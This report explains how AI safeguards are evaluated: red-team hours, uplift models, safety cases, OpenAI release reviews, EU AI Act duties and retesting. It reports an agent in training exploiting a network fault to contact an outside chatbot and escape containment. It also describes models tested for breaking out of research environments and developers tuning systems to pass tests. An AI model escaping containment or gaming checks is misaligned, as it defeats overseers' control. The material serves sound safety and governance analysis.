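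The developer first has experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Each member of a red team then tries to get the assistant to fulfil them, which produces a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. The developer measures the effect of account bans separately, because constant bans would interrupt the search for jailbreaks. Testers are told when they would have been banned but keep their accounts, and for each ban the developer adds the time that a second team needed to get past the identity checks. If a tester worked for ten hours and would have lost three accounts, each taking four hours to replace, the total would be 22 hours.

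An "uplift model" uses these hours to estimate risk. It predicts how long novices would persist with an attempt to cause harm, and how their chance of success grows with time. A novice here has less than $30,000 and little relevant experience. The model then compares the risk with and without the assistant. The safeguards lower the risk if they take up so much of a novice's time that the attempt fails or never starts.

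The uplift model gives a red-team result a definite place in a decision, which a success rate alone lacks. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* calls this model the critical link between safeguard performance and overall risk. But some of the uplift model's inputs are expert judgements collected by survey, so the final figure can look more exact than the evidence behind it. The argument holds only if the red team is more competent on average than real novices and the AI model behaves in the test as it does in use.

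Clymer and colleagues' safety case also covers future risk. The red team keeps working after release, and the developer estimates how high the risk could rise in the next month, assuming it needs that long to respond. They call the month an arbitrary stand-in. If the forecast approaches T, the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access. The case also includes a claim that the safeguards will stay in place throughout. A penetration tester who got into the developer's servers and switched off a filter would refute that claim, however good the red-team results were.

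### Release decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI does not yet claim to have arguments this complete. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but concedes that it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

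OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes the decisions that this documentation would support. A model moves from research to use by staff to public release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report on the document, says that a safety review covers both the model and its safeguards before each move. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

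The evidence that matters changes between research and public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust the model's behaviour. It has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or break out of the research environment, which resembles a penetration test. Before public release, it uses automated attacks to check the robustness of its most advanced models, and outsiders also test the most capable ones.

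An incident on 20 September provides evidence about containment that robustness scores and penetration tests would not normally supply. An agent in training exploited a fault in the network's address system to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but this does not shorten the time a person takes to decide to give one.

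A buyer can't rely on the developer's decision alone. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers severe risks, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A diverted supplier payment is far less severe, so a model can pass the developer's review and still be too risky for the firm using the office assistant.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act places security duties on providers of high-risk AI systems in Article 15, and on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models in Article 55. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in both articles.

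Article 15, published in full on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. In the instructions for use, the provider must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The article does not require the provider to declare a robustness score, and it does not mention penetration tests. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, but sets no minimum figure.

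The article also uses "robustness" differently from how most AI security researchers use it. Its paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when the system interacts with people or other systems. The article puts adversarial examples under cybersecurity, along with poisoned training data and attacks on confidentiality. A good adversarial robustness score therefore gives a provider evidence mainly for the cybersecurity duty, and the provider would need other tests for the robustness duty.

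Article 15 does not apply yet. Most of the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published that July, amended the Act. Among its reasons were delays in preparing the technical standards that providers need. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives two new dates for the article, and the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms them:

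- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates

An assistant that summarises mail and finds files would probably not be high-risk, but one that ranked job applicants probably would be, because employment is on the first list.

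Article 55 comes closer to naming one of the two instruments, because it requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The article sets no required success rate. Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code's security measures mostly protect a model's weights from theft, and they include outside security reviews and red teaming to check that protection. These checks are closer to a penetration test than to a robustness score, and they don't measure how well a chatbot resists prompt injection.

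OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to meet this code. The framework's listed protections for unreleased weights include encryption, approval by several people and detailed logs. It also lists independent assessments as a check on security. A buyer who reads that a vendor follows the code therefore learns something about the vendor's security programme, but still has to ask for attack results on the product.

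### The dispute over fixed thresholds

A law or contract could go further and set a pass mark, such as fewer than 1% of attacks succeeding. The AI Security Institute argues that thresholds based on measurements of safeguards would make release decisions transparent. Anyone with the results can check whether a system passed, and vendors who take the same test face the same rule. Without a threshold set in advance, a company under pressure to launch can find a reason to accept a disappointing score.

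The main objection is that developers will tune their systems to the test. Sometimes this happens because the attacks have leaked into the training data. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list held-out private evaluations among the defences against this. Developers can also pass a test they have never seen by trying often enough. Suppose a system passes if none of 300 attacks succeeds. A system on which attacks have a true success rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing. But if a developer tests 20 such variants and the results are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one passes. The released variant is then no better than the others, even though the developer hasn't cheated. It would fail a second test with 300 new attacks about 95% of the time.

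A single threshold also doesn't account for how many attacks a system receives. The same 0.1% success rate leads to ten successful attacks a month at the firm with the office assistant, but about one every ten months at a firm that receives 100 hostile messages a month. Clymer and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the threshold on expected harm instead of on the score. However, a developer who wants to pass can then adjust the assumptions in the uplift model, which an outsider will find harder to detect than a failed test.

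OpenAI's framework sets performance thresholds in advance that indicate when a model may have become capable of severe harm, and staff then weigh other evidence, such as expert red teaming. These thresholds concern the model's capability, not its resistance to attack. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so, and therefore needed stronger safeguards. A robustness score could help show whether those safeguards are strong enough, but not whether the model needs them.

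Judgement is less open to abuse when it can only make a decision stricter. OpenAI reports that it has treated some models as above a capability threshold, without direct evidence that they were, because it could not rule out the possibility. A buyer follows the same rule by using a minimum score only to reject systems. The buyer can still check whether a system meets the minimum, but meeting it is not enough for the vendor to win the sale.

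### The case for outside testers

A developer that tests its own product chooses the attacks, knows which results would delay the launch, and may overlook the same weaknesses as the people who built the defences. Outside testers have different habits and less to lose from a bad result. The AI Security Institute recommends that third parties gather the evidence or assess the developer's evidence. It also sees value in letting them criticise the final justification and in publishing a redacted version of it.

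Independent testers are of limited use without enough access. Those who can reach only the public product may miss a weakness that would be obvious from the logs, or report a danger that a hidden control already prevents. Deeper access creates a risk of leaks and takes up staff time. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot that places assessors inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The publication rules matter because a company that controls what its assessors may publish can still hide a bad result.

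Few buyers could arrange anything similar. The firm with the office assistant can more realistically ask who chose the attacks, who paid for the test, and whether the testers could publish without the vendor's approval. It can also pay for a penetration test of its own installation.

### When to test again

OpenAI's framework requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. Any AI system's owner can likewise record, next to each test result, the changes that would make it out of date. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* includes new agent frameworks and new ways around safeguards among the reasons for testing again, so a model may need another test even if its developer has not changed it.

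For the office assistant, the exposure calculation helps to show which test each change calls for.

| Change | Assumption in doubt | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor updates the model or its fallback | The 0.1% success rate | Rerun the robustness test and all earlier successful attacks |
| Someone rewrites the standing instructions | The 0.1% success rate | Rerun the same tests, and check that ordinary tasks still work |
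| The assistant gains a tool, such as access to payments | The 95% containment and the severity of harm | Revise the threat model and run a penetration test of the new tool |
| A researcher publishes a new attack | The 0.1% success rate | Try the attack and variations on it |
| The number of hostile messages doubles | The 10,000 messages | Recalculate, with no new test |

The firm will learn of some of these changes only if the vendor reports them, so the contract should require notice of model updates and permit testing. Testing at fixed intervals is a useful fallback because some changes may still be missed. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI revises its model reports after further training or riskier integrations, with a check every six months.

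Retesting takes many attempts when the success rate is low. If a rewritten prompt raised the rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, the monthly chance of a harmful event would rise from 39% to 63%, but the firm would need about 12,000 attempts on each version for the difference to reach two standard errors. A stronger attacker makes changes easier to detect. If it succeeded 10% of the time against the old prompt and 20% against the new one, about 100 independent attempts on each would give equally strong evidence. The firm could use the stronger attacker after every update and run the larger test only when that attacker's success rate rises.
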